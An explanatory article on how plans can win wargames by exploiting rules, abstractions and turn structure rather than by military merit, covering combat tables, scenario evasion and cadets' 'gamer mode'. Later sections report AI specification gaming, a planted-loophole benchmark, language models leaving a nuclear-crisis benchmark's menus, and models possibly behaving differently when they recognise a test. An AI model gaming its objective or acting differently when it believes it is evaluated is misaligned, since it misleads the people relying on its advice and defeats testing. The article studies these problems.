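# Strategic advice that exploits the rules, abstractions and turn structure of wargames

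## What a wargame is and why winning it can differ from winning the war

A wargame is a model of armed conflict in which players make decisions for the opposing sides and no real forces move. Two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, developed its modern form in the 1820s, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), and armed forces have used it since to train officers and test plans. The game represents war through rules, tables and turns that differ from the real thing in many ways, and a plan can win by exploiting one of those differences. If a staff officer or an AI adviser (an AI system that proposes courses of action to human decision-makers) then recommends that plan for a real campaign because it scored well, the advice is bad.

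Suppose Blue must take a port before a Red armoured division, a day's drive away, arrives. Each turn represents one day, and a unit that moves next to an enemy unit must halt until the next turn. The Blue player places three companies of fuel trucks at intervals along the road. The division halts at the first on Monday, destroys it and halts at the second on Tuesday, and destroys that and halts at the third on Wednesday. By then Blue holds the port. Real tanks would have gone through the trucks in minutes. The rule is reasonable, since troops do slow down near an enemy, but its designer had riflemen and guns in mind.

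### The vocabulary

A wargame is usually defined, following the analyst Peter Perla, as a model or simulation of warfare that involves no activity by actual forces and in which the players' decisions and the course of events affect each other. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) adopts this definition. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* reserves the word for games with human players and classes a contest between programs as computer analysis. The distinction is useful, but a rule that lets fuel trucks stop a division has the same flaw whether a program or an officer places the trucks.

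By convention, Blue is one's own side and Red is the enemy. The scenario sets out the opening situation and each side's forces and goals. Play proceeds in turns, each covering anything from a few minutes to months of the war. An umpire, who belongs to the control staff and to neither side, announces the results of the moves. Deciding those results is called adjudication, and it can work in several ways. In rule-bound adjudication, fixed rules and tables determine every result. In adjudication by judgement, umpires decide from their professional experience. In adjudication by argument, the method used in matrix games, a player gives reasons why an action should succeed, the others give reasons against, and a short discussion settles the outcome.

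The combat results table is the best-known tool of rule-bound games. The player divides the attacker's strength by the defender's, finds the column for that ratio, rolls a die to pick the row, and reads off a result such as a retreat or the loss of a unit. Some games leave out the die, so the same ratio always gives the same result.

An umpire free to use his own judgment would have let the Red division past the trucks. But Rubel points out that umpires in freely adjudicated games often know what situation the sponsor needs next and work backward to find a plausible way to reach it. He argues that such a game can expose a plan's defects but cannot show who would win. A game that runs strictly by its rules isn't steered this way, so its outcomes deserve more weight if the rules are good. So the games whose scores deserve the most weight are also the ones in which a player can most easily win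 by exploiting a rule.

### Where the game parts from the war

*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study by the American research organisation CNA with the Naval War College, breaks professional wargames into their elements to examine how they fail. Some of these elements surround the play, such as the game's purpose, the people who take part, the analysis afterwards and the audience for the results. Any element can spoil a game, but four of them provide most of its picture of the war.

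- The scenario can leave political limits unstated, so that players plan a pre-emptive strike that a real government would be unlikely to approve.
- The database, which holds the forces, their capabilities and the terrain, can contain a wrong figure, such as a missile range twice the true one.
- The models, the formulas and tables that turn moves into results, can outlive the facts behind them.
- The rules can force events into a shape they do not have in war, as with the fuel trucks.

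An essay by Rubel, which Weuve and colleagues reprint, describes a wargame that relied on an outdated model. The Naval War College used a large computer simulation to adjudicate a student game, and the students commanding Blue's aircraft kept complaining about their results. The staff discovered that the program gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25 percent effectiveness at night, a figure someone had entered years earlier, before aircraft had infrared imaging or night-vision goggles. They found the error because the players knew enough about flying to object. A player without that knowledge, or a program trained only on results, would have learned to keep aircraft on the ground after dark.

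### Game artifacts

Rubel uses the term "game artifact" for a defect in the simulation that corrupts the game's links between cause and effect. In his simplest example, an umpire looks up an engagement in the wrong weapons-effects table, and the false result taints every later decision that players base on it. In another, a computer fault shows a Red unit far from its true position, and Blue acts on the display. Rubel distinguishes such a fault from the fog of war. Ignorance that follows from the limits of a side's reconnaissance belongs in the game because commanders face it too, but a software fault that the designers never meant to represent anything does not belong there.

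The umpire with the wrong table misapplies the rules, but the fuel trucks win when everyone applies them correctly. The fuel trucks are a rule exploit, a move that wins because of an artifact of the game and would not work in the situation the game represents. Wargamers use the pejorative "gamey" for play that wins through mastery of the rules with moves no real commander would make. Weuve and colleagues borrow a stronger notion, the degenerative strategy, from the game designers Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman. It is a way of playing that wins every time, usually because of a flaw in the design, though Weuve and colleagues add that the designers may have had good reason to accept the flaw as a simplification.

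Artifacts of a game can also end up as doctrine. In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, a small cell of experts played the national leadership in a crisis on the brink of war. Under pressure from the game's directors, the cell made quick, aggressive decisions, and Blue's commanders struck first and won a smashing victory. The judgement afterwards was that the game had shown the value of networked computers in speeding up command. Rubel, who watched the game, thought the leadership's behaviour was too unrealistic to support such a judgement. He notes that players in general are bolder than they would be with lives at stake.

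This is why Rubel calls the knowledge gained from wargames conditional. An engineer who combines accepted formulas, accurate measurements and sound materials can be very sure that a bridge will stand. A pollster can be less sure about a population, and a game theorist's answer depends on how freely the opponent may choose. A wargame depends on all of that and on many variables of war that it may or may not include. At its best, he says, it can indicate possibilities and likely links between cause and effect. Someone must still judge whether the link that decided the game also exists in real war.

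### Why a gap is not in itself a fault

Designers cannot close every gap between a game and a war, since a perfect representation of a war would be a war, and Rubel argues that they should not try. A game brings one aspect of war into view by leaving others out. Too much detail can hide a relationship at least as well as a missing factor can, so he asks for as much fidelity as possible without including factors that have no clear bearing on the game's purpose. NATO Allied Command Transformation goes further and warns that the desire for realism can ruin a game. The two disagree about how much a game can leave out. Rubel thinks that even chess and Go can yield valid knowledge, and cites generals who praised them as preparation for battle, while the NATO handbook denies that chess offers any meaningful insight into contemporary conflict.

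Whether a gap is harmful depends on what the game is used for. Weuve and colleagues describe a crude model of air combat that works well enough in a game about moving supplies, where it only has to produce some plausible losses. In a game about air combat, the same model's simplifications decide the result. Similarly, the halting rule would do no harm in a game about shipping an army overseas, but it ruins a game about delaying tanks. Some omissions may also push play in one direction. Emery (2021) hypothesised that highly abstract, computer-assisted wargames tend towards escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the ethical and other non-material consequences of conflict. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) draws a lesson for simulation design from this idea, which remains a hypothesis.

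### Score, merit and artifact

Computer scientists have seen cases similar to the fuel trucks. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use that name for behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without achieving what its author intended, such as a student copying someone else's homework. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier AI models tested across eight environments exploited their specifications, though at very different rates.

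For wargames a simple piece of bookkeeping helps. Let S(p) be the score that a plan p earns in the game, averaged over the dice. Let M(p) be its merit: how well the same plan would serve that side in the real situation, expressed on the same scale. Call the difference A(p), the artifact term. Then

S(p) = M(p) + A(p).

This is true by definition and does not yet show how large A is. It covers faults in both the victory conditions and the tables. Weuve and colleagues mention players who win the game by starting a global war, which gives a high S, a very low M and a very large A.

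Artifacts distort a comparison of plans when they favour some plans over others. An artifact that adds the same amount to every plan's score leaves the ranking unchanged. Say a truck plan scores 80, of which 30 is merit and 50 is artifact, while a plan to mine the road scores 65, of which 60 is merit and 5 is artifact. The truck plan wins by 15 points in the game, but the mines are better by 30 in the war. Anyone who picks the top scorer from a long list of plans will tend to pick one with a large artifact as well as large merit.

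In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues formalize this for AI systems that learn from a reward. They call a proxy reward, the one the system trains on, unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. By that standard the port game is hackable, because moving from mines to trucks raises the score but lowers the merit.

Luck can also decide a wargame. In a board game designed by a Naval War College class, a small Red force needed a one or a two on a ten-sided die to score a hit. It rolled one or the other five times in a row, against odds of about three thousand to one, and badly damaged a larger Blue fleet. "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" the Blue player protested. Rubel would call such a result an artifact too, when the dice stand for parts of war that nobody has modelled. Over a thousand games, though,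 Red's luck would average out, while the trucks would still stop the division every time.

### Winning, learning and testing

How much the artifact term matters depends on what the player wants. If the aim is only to win, A is worth as much as M, and the trucks are excellent play. An officer who plays to learn how to delay armour gets no practice from them and may pick up a bad habit. A staff that uses the game to test a plan gets a false positive, which is the worst of these outcomes if anyone acts on it. NATO Allied Command Transformation similarly distinguishes learning wargames, which give players experience, from analytic ones, which give information to whoever asked for the game.

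What an event in a wargame means also depends on the game's purpose. Rubel imagines two games in which Blue loses several ships of the same class. The first tests how well the ships defend themselves. In the second, umpires sink the ships on purpose to see how headquarters handles the reports. Anyone who adds up the losses from both games will draw an unsupported conclusion about the ships, because only the first game tested their defenses.

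These aims are hard to separate in practice, because games depend on players wanting to win. Rubel treats it as a basic assumption of wargaming that players will make the best decisions they can, and he counts bored or alienated players, who stop trying, as another source of artifacts. An exercise therefore needs competitive players, but trying to win also leads them to exploits like the trucks.

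### Why the war seldom corrects the score

Measuring A requires knowing M, which can only be learned from the war itself. Most wars that staffs plan for never happen. When one does, the commander carries out a single plan, and nobody learns what the rejected plans would have achieved. Most games are also played only once, and a second run with other players would go differently.

A good game can also change the war that would have tested its results. In 1905 Major General Grierson ran a five-month British game of a German attack on France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game only 22 were running by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and France fell before the British could intervene. The UK Ministry of Defence credits the game with prompting changes to the mobilisation and crossing plans. The 1914 crossing therefore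 tested the improved plans, and the plan that failed in the game was never tried in war.

The same handbook has a few cases in which later events did test a game's result. On the day Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US Joint Staff asked Mark Herman, designer of the commercial board game Gulf Strike, to adapt it to the crisis, and he had it running within five hours. In his game the war took two turns with almost no American losses, contrary to what the Army's analysts expected. The ground war of 1991 was short and one-sided. That counts in the game's favour, but one correct forecast of a lopsided result does not show which of its rules were right, and people are more likely to retell forecasts that came true.

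The Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit was better placed to check its games against real combat. From 1942 its staff played out U-boat attacks on convoys, and the games suggested that the submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships rather than firing from outside the perimeter, which proved correct. Convoy battles continued while the games went on, so there was a fair chance that combat would expose a wrong idea within months.

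Researchers can avoid this difficulty by planting the flaws themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a benchmark of 21 text-based games with planted loopholes, which reports how often an AI model uses a loophole and how often it wins without one. These two rates come close to measuring A and M separately. The method works because the designers know where every planted loophole is. Wargame designers have no such list, and they would fix any loopholes they knew about.

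## Rejecting the exercise's premises

Facilitators use the term "fighting the scenario" for contesting or evading an exercise's premises instead of deciding within them. For example, a player might insist that Red would never send an armoured division down that road, or that Blue's reconnaissance would have spotted it a week earlier, and argue the point at length. The Blue player who strings fuel trucks along the road, by contrast, has accepted the port, the road and the division.

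The usual remedy is a rule in the opening briefing. "Don't fight the scenario" is a heading in NYC Emergency Management's *Tabletop Exercise Toolkit Participant Guide*, which is for organisations that talk through their emergency plans around a table. Players must assume that the scenario is plausible and that events occur as presented, because an exercise with a fixed finishing time has to skip hours and simplify, and a player who disputes every shortcut uses up the time. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2020), has almost the same rule in its template for exercise briefings, and adds a promise that there are no "hidden agendas" or "trick questions", which matters because players who suspect a trick will prepare for it.

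### What evasion does to the findings

The simplest way to reject an exercise's premises is to deny that the opening events could happen. While players argue about this, nobody decides anything, so the organisation doesn't learn whether its plan for those events works. Weuve and colleagues, using a term from Salen and Zimmerman, call a player who refuses to acknowledge the game at all a spoil-sport. Officers rarely go that far, but bored players do step out of their roles, and Weuve and colleagues warn that they tend to lead others to do the same.

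Other players accept the events but ask for extra forces or time to deal with them, such as a brigade of helicopters or three more days of warning. If the umpire agrees, the game tests a force that the real staff won't have, and the staff learns nothing about its plan from a Blue victory. NYC Emergency Management therefore allows players only the assets their organisations already own.

Such demands are hardest to refuse when they come from senior people. Stephen Downes-Martin of the US Naval War College watched a retired three-star officer, who was leading a team of players, redesign a game during play. In *Your boss, players and sponsor* (2012), he reports that this seriously damaged the results for the serving four-star officer who had commissioned the game, and he blames the game director for lacking the skill and courage to object. He thinks senior players are chosen for their knowledge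 of operations, which does not help them foresee how a mid-game change will affect the rest of the design.

Players can also evade the premises less visibly, by answering an easier question. Weuve and colleagues observe that people who play roles above their own experience drift towards the level they know. For example, a junior officer cast as president starts choosing targets. The game still produces decisions and its record looks normal, but nobody has dealt with the president's problem. A report that treats those choices as evidence about national policy will be wrong, and only someone who watched the play is likely to notice.

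Players can also plan around the script. If the organisers have booked two days and flown in an expert on mines, a shrewd player will expect mines on the second morning. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who did something similar in NAVTAG, a computer game that the US Navy once used for training. He kept his radars off until the program switched from two-minute turns to thirty-second turns. He knew from the switch that missiles were on their way, a warning he would not have had at sea, so he turned the radars on and fired at the missiles. He broke no rule and disputed no premise, but his success didn't show that he knew when a ship should turn on its radars.

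### The case for the players

A player who objects to a scenario's premise is sometimes right. Weuve and colleagues consider a scenario flawed if it is "artificially constrained", meaning that it offers only some of the realistic options when the game's objectives don't require the restriction. They add that a restriction can be legitimate. For example, a game meant to compare military options may leave out diplomacy even though a government would try diplomacy first.

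A ban on objecting makes it harder to tell whether a constraint was needed, because players comply either way. The exercise report then records that they chose an air strike, even though the scenario offered them little else. NYC Emergency Management's feedback form asks players after the exercise to rate from one to five whether the scenario was plausible and realistic, and to say what they would change. By then they have made their decisions under the premise, and a low rating doesn't show which event they found implausible.

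Forbidding objections may also change how people play. In *Unexpected game calculations in educational wargaming*, Frank (2011) studied cadets who played a commercial strategy game as part of a course in war science. When the game calculated battle results they did not expect, players could enter what he calls Gamer Mode, in which they reject the idea that the game accurately portrays warfare. A player who has stopped believing in the game and may not argue with it has little reason to keep playing it as if it were a war. Allowing objections would at least help the organisers notice when this happens.

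Those who defend the ban mostly want objections to come earlier. Downes-Martin wants the game director to meet prospective team leaders during design, explain the sponsor's objectives, adopt any good ideas, ask for a commitment to play the game as designed, and turn away anyone who won't commit. If a player later tries to redesign the game, the director asks him to stop. If he refuses, the director halts play, brings in the sponsor and the director's superiors, and documents any change they order. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), written by a group of practitioners he chaired, similarly advises against letting senior leaders derail a game in progress to suit agendas other than the sponsor's. But it also says a good game should have a plausible scenario and make participants confront and test assumptions.

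Which assumptions are open to challenge is not always clear. "Red needs a week to mobilise" may be both a premise of the scenario and the weakest point in Blue's plan. Early consultation catches errors that are visible on paper, but it would probably have missed the night setting in the Naval War College's simulation, described in the previous section, because nobody suspected it until aircraft began to fail.

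### Separating an objection from an evasion

A facilitator who has to judge an objection on the spot can treat it as useful if it contains a claim about the real situation that someone can check, and if the player keeps making decisions in the meantime. It is an evasion if it contains no such claim or if the player uses the claim as a reason to stop. The facilitator can consider later whether the objection is correct and whether the game's purpose requires the premise anyway.

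The students who commanded Blue's aircraft in that simulation pass this test. The staff could check their complaint by examining the program, and the students evidently kept playing while they made it. They also stood to gain from a correction, so self-interest alone is a poor sign of evasion. A ban on objecting would have left the wrong figure in the program. But Rubel admits that finding it took extensive digging, and no staff can do that for every complaint while players wait. The sensible course is to write the objection down, keep playing and investigate between moves.

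The Japanese navy's May 1942 rehearsal of its attack on Midway is a contrasting case, though the evidence for it here is thinner, since it comes from a consultancy's essay, *Operational Wargaming*. A random result in the game sank two Japanese carriers, and some senior participants objected. They could fairly have asked whether the odds of such a hit were realistic. But the umpires habitually revised unfavourable results in Japan's favour, whether or not those results were realistic. American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers at Midway the following month. That does not prove the game's result was realistic, but if the staff had let it stand, they would have had to plan for losing carriers.

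### AI models that leave the menu

Language models reject premises too, and their refusals are easier to study because researchers can give a model the same scenario many times. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They told eight models to act as an adviser and choose exactly one of the listed options. They varied the country being advised and added sentences to the text to make 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to every model five times, with the options in random order.

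Outright refusal was rare. GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, had the most failures, with five refusals and just over 200 other responses without a valid answer, out of about 47,600. In one case it declined to advise Russia on a treaty banning nuclear tests, saying that such decisions needed expertise beyond its role. By the test above this is an evasion, because it makes no checkable claim about the treaty. Outside an exercise, though, many people would prefer a model that declines to give nuclear advice.

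An answer from DeepSeek-V3.2 is harder to classify. The scenario concerned an unstable regime that had bought nuclear material, and mentioned that some people favoured diplomatic or economic measures. The choices were a military operation, covert sabotage or no action. The model answered "D", an option that did not exist, and explained that it meant the diplomatic measures. Jensen and colleagues counted this as a failure to answer. It was, but a human player could also reasonably have pointed out that the diplomatic option was missing.

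To see how much the menus left out, the researchers repeated a small sample of prompts with "None of the above" added and asked any model that chose it to describe an alternative. Models chose it in 12 of 64 responses about escalation and 28 of 72 in the other domains. On arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation, whereas the original menu had offered only cooperation or no cooperation. The two experts who had written the scenarios then independently assessed the 40 alternatives. For 28 of the 40, at least one expert matched the proposal to the answer that the same model had usually given from the original menu. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. The sample is small and the experts were assessing their own menus, but the results suggest that the original arms control menu lacked the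 answer that models preferred.

Models also add premises. The scenarios leave out present-day alliances so that any state can fill the role. When ERNIE, Baidu's model, advised Japan against building a bomb, its advice relied partly on the American nuclear umbrella, which the scenario had not mentioned. A human player might well do the same, but a facilitator can tell him whether the alliance exists in the game. Nobody corrects a model that only answers a single question.

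### Wording and framing

Premises can change an answer even when no one objects to them. For the escalation scenarios, Jensen and colleagues compared a plain version with versions that added two sentences. One presented the situation as a threat to the state's survival or vital interests, and the other raised a strategic or smaller tactical nuclear strike as a possible response. The researchers then measured how often each model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

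The strategic version raised that rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The tactical version had a significant effect only on DeepSeek, at 5.4 points. For most of the models, neither version made a significant difference. Whether a shift is a mistake is also debatable. News that some officials favour a strike does not change the military situation, but an adviser should take into account an assessment that the state may not survive. Because the survival sentence never appeared alone, the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the news about officials.

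Changing the country the adviser served had a larger effect. Averaged over the models, the nuclear rate was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since states have different nuclear doctrines and an adviser may be right to follow them.

All of these differences are quite noisy. The five runs of the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time, and DeepSeek gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same prompt in 42 percent of cases. An officer who tried each wording once could not tell a framing effect from chance.

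Jensen and colleagues summarise earlier work with similar findings. Shrivastava and colleagues found that language models made different decisions when a crisis simulation was reworded, and also when it was simply run again. Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese rather than English. A facilitator would regard such details as incidental to the exercise. They would be just as incidental in a real crisis, where a staff officer also has to word the question, so an AI adviser would have the same weakness there.

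### Recognising the test

A model may also recognise that it is in an exercise and behave differently as a result. Human players always know they are in one, and they adjust. Weuve and colleagues note that players often change their behaviour when they believe officials from their own service are watching. Organisers do not know whether a model has treated the scenario as a test, or how that would change its behaviour. It might be more cautious because it expects an examiner to reward caution, or bolder because it believes nothing is at stake.

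Suppose a model treats a share r of the runs as tests. It threatens nuclear force at rate a in those runs and at rate b in the runs it takes to be real. The exercise then measures

ra + (1 − r)b,

while a commander who consults the model in a war needs to know b. With invented figures of r = 0.8, a = 5 percent and b = 20 percent, the exercise reports 8 percent and the commander gets 20. More runs would not close the gap.

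Jensen and colleagues do not measure r. They give models a short crisis scenario, lettered options and a required reply format, which looks much more like an exam than staff work, and they stress that this format is not meant to represent how anyone should use these models. Their finding that models chose actual nuclear use in under 2 percent of escalation responses therefore describes how models answer that kind of question. Payne's simulated crises, in which models lead opposing states over many turns, are less like an exam, though a model could still recognise them as invented.

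Discarding every run in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test would not recover b. A model can respond to signs of a test without writing about them. The runs that do mention a test probably come from the least believable scenarios, so discarding them also changes the set of problems being measured. A better comparison would give the model the same decision twice, once as an exercise and once within a routine planning task with ordinary documents and no menu of options. If the recommendations differ more than they do between identical runs, the exercise score is a poor guide to the advice a commander would get.

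## Playing the combat tables and unit rules

A player can accept every premise of a scenario and still win by arranging his units to suit the arithmetic of the combat rules. These rules convert forces into results in coarse steps, so a single extra company can decide a battle if it completes a step, but extra units that don't complete one change nothing.

### From counters to columns

In most board wargames each unit is a cardboard counter with its combat strength printed on it, and units attack enemies in neighbouring hexagons, or hexes, on the map. *Combat Resolution*, a chapter by a designer of hobby wargames, explains how the combat results table works. Players compare the combined strength of the attacking units with the defender's, so 12 points against 4 make 3:1. If 9 attack 6 the ratio is 1.5:1, which most classic games round down to 1:1. Besides retreats and lost units, the table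 can produce an exchange, in which both sides lose troops. Mountains may shift the attack a column or two on the table in the defender's favour.

Designers fill in these tables largely by judgement. The chapter's author types results into a spreadsheet, changes them until they look right, and changes them again after test games. The chapter's sample table has seven columns and uses a six-sided die, so its 42 entries cover every battle in the game. A player can read them all before moving a unit, and often knows the enemy's exact strength too.

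In this sample table, which is meant only as a starting point, the chance of destroying the defender, outright or in an exchange, is two in six at 2:1, 3:1 and 4:1. A player who mainly wants to destroy units should therefore make two attacks at 2:1 rather than one at 4:1. This risks more retreats and exchanges but doubles the expected kills with the same troops.

Rounding the odds creates larger jumps. Skeleton Code Machine's *The Anvil of Probability* describes an attack in the hobby game Tactics II with 10 strength points against 12. The game's chart rounds this to 1:2, so an attacker with five-sixths of the defender's strength fights as if he had half, and a roll of five eliminates him.

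Under the rules in *Ground Combat*, an attack at odds above the combat table's last column uses that column, so the extra strength has no effect. If the last column is 6:1, 60 points against 10 do as well as 100 against 10, and a careful player sends the other 40 elsewhere.

### One point moved

In an invented example, Blue has 58 strength points next to two Red units of 10 points each. Odds round down, and an attack succeeds with probability 2/6 at 2:1 and 4/6 at 3:1. If Blue sends 29 points against each unit, both attacks are at 2.9:1, which rounds down to 2:1. If Blue moves one point from one attack to the other, the odds become 3:1 (30 against 10) and 2:1 (28 against 10), so one attack's chance of success doubles and the other's stays the same.

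| Blue's points | Odds after rounding | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 and 29 | 2:1 and 2:1 | 2/6 + 2/6 = 0.67 |
| 30 and 28 | 3:1 and 2:1 | 4/6 + 2/6 = 1.0 |
| 30 and 20, with 8 held back | 3:1 and 2:1 | 4/6 + 2/6 = 1.0 |

Moving one point in 58 raises the expected successes by half and doubles the chance that both attacks succeed, from 1/9 to 2/9. In war, so small a change would have almost no effect, and no staff could measure either side's strength precisely enough to plan around it. In the game, the twenty-first to twenty-ninth points in an attack add nothing, and the thirtieth adds 1/3 to the chance of success. Practised players therefore learn to reach each threshold exactly and use the remaining points elsewhere, as the last row shows. Hobbyists call this factor counting.

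To see how much of the gain comes from rounding, suppose the chance of success rises evenly from 2/6 at 2:1 to 4/6 at 3:1. Both splits, 29 and 29 or 30 and 28, then yield 1.27 expected successes. If the even rise is closer to the truth, the plans are equally good, and the artifact term is −0.60 for the even split and −0.27 for the uneven one. Rounding understates both plans, but it understates the even split more, which is the only reason the uneven split comes out ahead.

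In *Odds and Ends*, Russell, a designer who likes odds tables, still finds counting points to reach the next ratio "tedious and gamey". In his example, a player piles up 20 points against 7 and gets only 2:1, because 3:1 needs 21. Some games round to the nearest whole number instead, so 18 against 7 counts as 3:1. Rounding only moves the threshold. Against 10 points, players would count to 25 instead of 30.

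Russell's fuller remedy combines this kind of rounding with fog of war, rules that hide the enemy's strength. Hidden strength helps even when odds still round down. If Blue knows only that each Red unit has 9, 10 or 11 points, all equally likely, the even split yields 0.89 expected successes and the uneven one 1.0. The advantage of counting factors falls from a half to an eighth.

Some designers use a differential table, which is based on subtracting one side's strength from the other's instead of dividing. *Combat Resolution* explains that 10 against 6 is +4 on such a table, so nobody has to round a ratio. The method is weak at the extremes, because 5 against 1 and 104 against 100 are also both +4. A fivefold advantage and a 4% advantage therefore fall in the same column unless the designer adds a correction for the ratio.

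Russell points out that rounding down can express a designer's view that combat favours the defender. In his own game about the Franco-Prussian War, the French round up when they attack and the Germans round down, so that the French army looks as good on paper as it did in 1870. Such a rule can describe typical battles well and still reward a player who brings exactly 30 points.

### The table against real battles

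Lawrence (2020), in *Force Ratios and CRTs*, compared one of Avalon Hill's earliest combat tables with 116 division-level engagements in Europe in 1944 and 1945. In the game, an attack at 1:1 wins one time in three, and an attack at 3:1 always wins. All 42 historical attacks at 2.71:1 or better succeeded, which fits the table well. But only 21 percent of the 48 attacks at between 1.15:1 and 1.88:1 failed, even though a table that rounds down would put all of them in the 1:1 column.

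A player trained on the game would therefore pass up attacks that really succeeded about four times in five. He would also overrate the step to 2:1, since the failure rate in the next band, from 1.95:1 to 2.56:1, was 10 percent. But commanders chose when to attack, and those who did so with a slender margin probably had surprise, good ground or a weakened enemy in their favour, so a randomly chosen attack at 1.5:1 might do much worse. Only five of the engagements were near parity or below, and all five attacks failed.

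Lawrence also describes a quirk of the exchange result in that game, where the defender removes everything and the attacker removes at least as much strength as the defender lost. If a single unit of 7 points attacks a unit of 3 and the result is an exchange, both units are removed. An attacker with a 4, a 2 and a 1 would remove the 2 and the 1 and keep the 4. Lawrence calls this having the right "spare change". Both attacks have the same odds, so the losses differ only because of how the publisher divided the strength among the counters.

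### Making poor units useful

Players can also exploit rules about when units must fight. *VitW Standard Rules*, for a hobby game between Allied and German armies, requires Allied units to attack adjacent German units in the combat phase. Such rules stop players from leaving units next to an enemy without attacking. They also reward what hobbyists call a soak-off, a hopeless attack made only to satisfy the requirement.

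With the invented table, suppose Blue has 32 points next to the same two Red units, must attack both, and has no chance of success at odds below 1:1. Two attacks of 16 points each yield 0.33 expected successes. Sending 30 points against one unit and a single 2-point unit against the other yields 0.67. Blue will probably lose the 2-point unit, but the player accepts that loss. Real commanders also make weak attacks, to hold enemy troops in place while the main attack happens elsewhere. Those attacks work by threatening or deceiving the enemy, but the 2-point attack, or soak-off, only has to satisfy the rule that Blue attack both units.

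In *The Third World War*, a unit with an attack strength of zero can join an attack. The rulebook explains that a player might want this because the unit can raise the average proficiency of the attacking force and may be allowed to advance afterwards. For example, if three regiments with a proficiency of 3 attack alongside an elite unit with a proficiency of 7 and no attack strength, the average rises from 3 to 4.

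Players can also use weak units to block an enemy, as with the fuel trucks on the road to the port. Many games give each unit a zone of control, usually the six hexes around it. Under the strictest common version, an enemy that enters the zone must stop there for the turn. Other versions make the enemy use extra movement points or forbid going straight from one controlled hex to another. Under the strict rule, a unit in every third hex closes a line, because each of the two empty hexes between neighbours is next to one of them. Ten units can hold up an army for a turn along thirty hexes, or 150 kilometres if a hex is five kilometres wide. Where the rule ignores strength, ten supply units can do this as well as ten tank battalions.

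A player who blocks this way loses the blocking units, so it matters how much each one is worth. *Combat Resolution* warns that if the columns for high odds are too harsh, "small units become disposable" and players stop caring about individual formations. When any unit in the enemy's path is likely to be destroyed, it makes sense to put the least valuable one there.

Rigid rules can also rule out what a sensible commander would do. *France 1944 Fixes*, a hobbyist's set of optional rules, amends a game in which the strength on the counters determines the odds of an attack. A real commander could commit only part of his force, so the optional rules let a player choose lower odds than his counters produce. Without this option, he would have to split units and count factors to lower the odds, and doing so would be closer to real practice than attacking at the odds the counters give.

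Finding these combinations takes more patience than military knowledge, which is partly why Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, did so well with the fleet-building rules of a space wargame.

### Gamer mode

In *Gaming the Game* (2012), Anders Frank of the Swedish National Defence College examined whether officers in training play this way by studying cadets who were using a wargame to learn ground tactics. He defines gamer mode as an attitude in which a player pursues goals that are best for winning the game but poor for learning what the exercise should teach. This definition covers more than the loss of belief in a game described in the previous section.

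Gamer mode came and went in every session Frank analysed, so it looks more like a response to the situation than a fixed trait of certain players. He suggests that it comes from the game itself, the educational setting and the players' earlier experience of games. He also found that the cadets understood the wargame differently from how their instructors expected. Observers can easily misjudge episodes of gamer mode because they must infer which goal a player is pursuing.

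Frank's doctoral thesis, *Gamer Mode* (2015), defines such players more sharply as behaving rationally with respect to the rules and irrationally with respect to the situation the game portrays. In the earlier notation, they raise S and ignore M. The thesis documents that explicit rewards or victory conditions contribute to this behavior by giving players a goal to chase, as does a game that fails to match their idea of war.

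### When the dice and the cadets disagree

The evidence about mismatched expectations comes from another study, published in 2011. Frank recorded 81 cadets playing The Operational Art of War, a commercial computer game, over three days. In his scenario, a NATO force advanced towards Monte Cassino in Italy against an opposing force of similar size. Teams of two or three played eight turns, then changed sides, for three rounds in all. From more than 440 hours of video, he picked five sessions, covering 11 cadets, in which at least one unit was destroyed. He left out the first round because beginners make mistakes. Small surprises were common, but he found at most three that visibly changed how people played.

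In one of these, a NATO reconnaissance troop with a single combat vehicle wiped out an entire artillery battalion. The cadet in charge of the guns, whom Frank calls Larry, kicked the table. Frank replayed the turn repeatedly, and the battalion died every time because the scenario had given it too few soldiers to protect itself. The scenario's designers had not expected anyone to attack with a reconnaissance troop.

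Larry did not ask why it had happened. Twenty minutes later he was planning to use his own reconnaissance troop, since these units "apparently have some superpowers". He no longer believed in the game as a simulation. He and his partner won a minor victory by going after points on the map in the last turn, although the game's earlier forecast had been defeat. Larry called the result ridiculous.

Another team lost all its vital manoeuvre units in a single attack. This was bad luck, since Frank never got such a bad result when he replayed the attack, but the game had also shown them that their chances were poor. The cadets blamed their own judgement. With no instructor nearby, they compared the attack with an earlier round, guessed correctly that the enemy units had supported one another, and concluded that they should have dug in.

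In the two cases, the flawed result drove a cadet into gamer mode, while the fair but unlucky one led to a good discussion. Frank concludes that a result that looks impossible can turn a cadet away from the exercise, but a surprise that might be plausible can make him think. An inexperienced cadet may find it hard to tell a flawed result from an unlucky one.

He also found that none of the teams that benefited from surprising results questioned them, looked for an explanation or visibly changed attitude. This may be the study's most important observation for anyone who uses games to test plans. The winner of an unrealistic battle, unlike the loser, has no motive to expose the fault, because the winning plan will look good in the report.

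### Can the debrief repair it?

Frank thinks gamer mode is mainly harmful, because cadets end up studying the game instead of tactics. He wants an instructor to step in during play, explain odd results and keep the players on track. In the 2011 study, cadets accepted an instructor's word more readily than the game's results. He thinks the debrief after the game is too late, because by then a cadet like Larry has spent the remaining turns chasing points.

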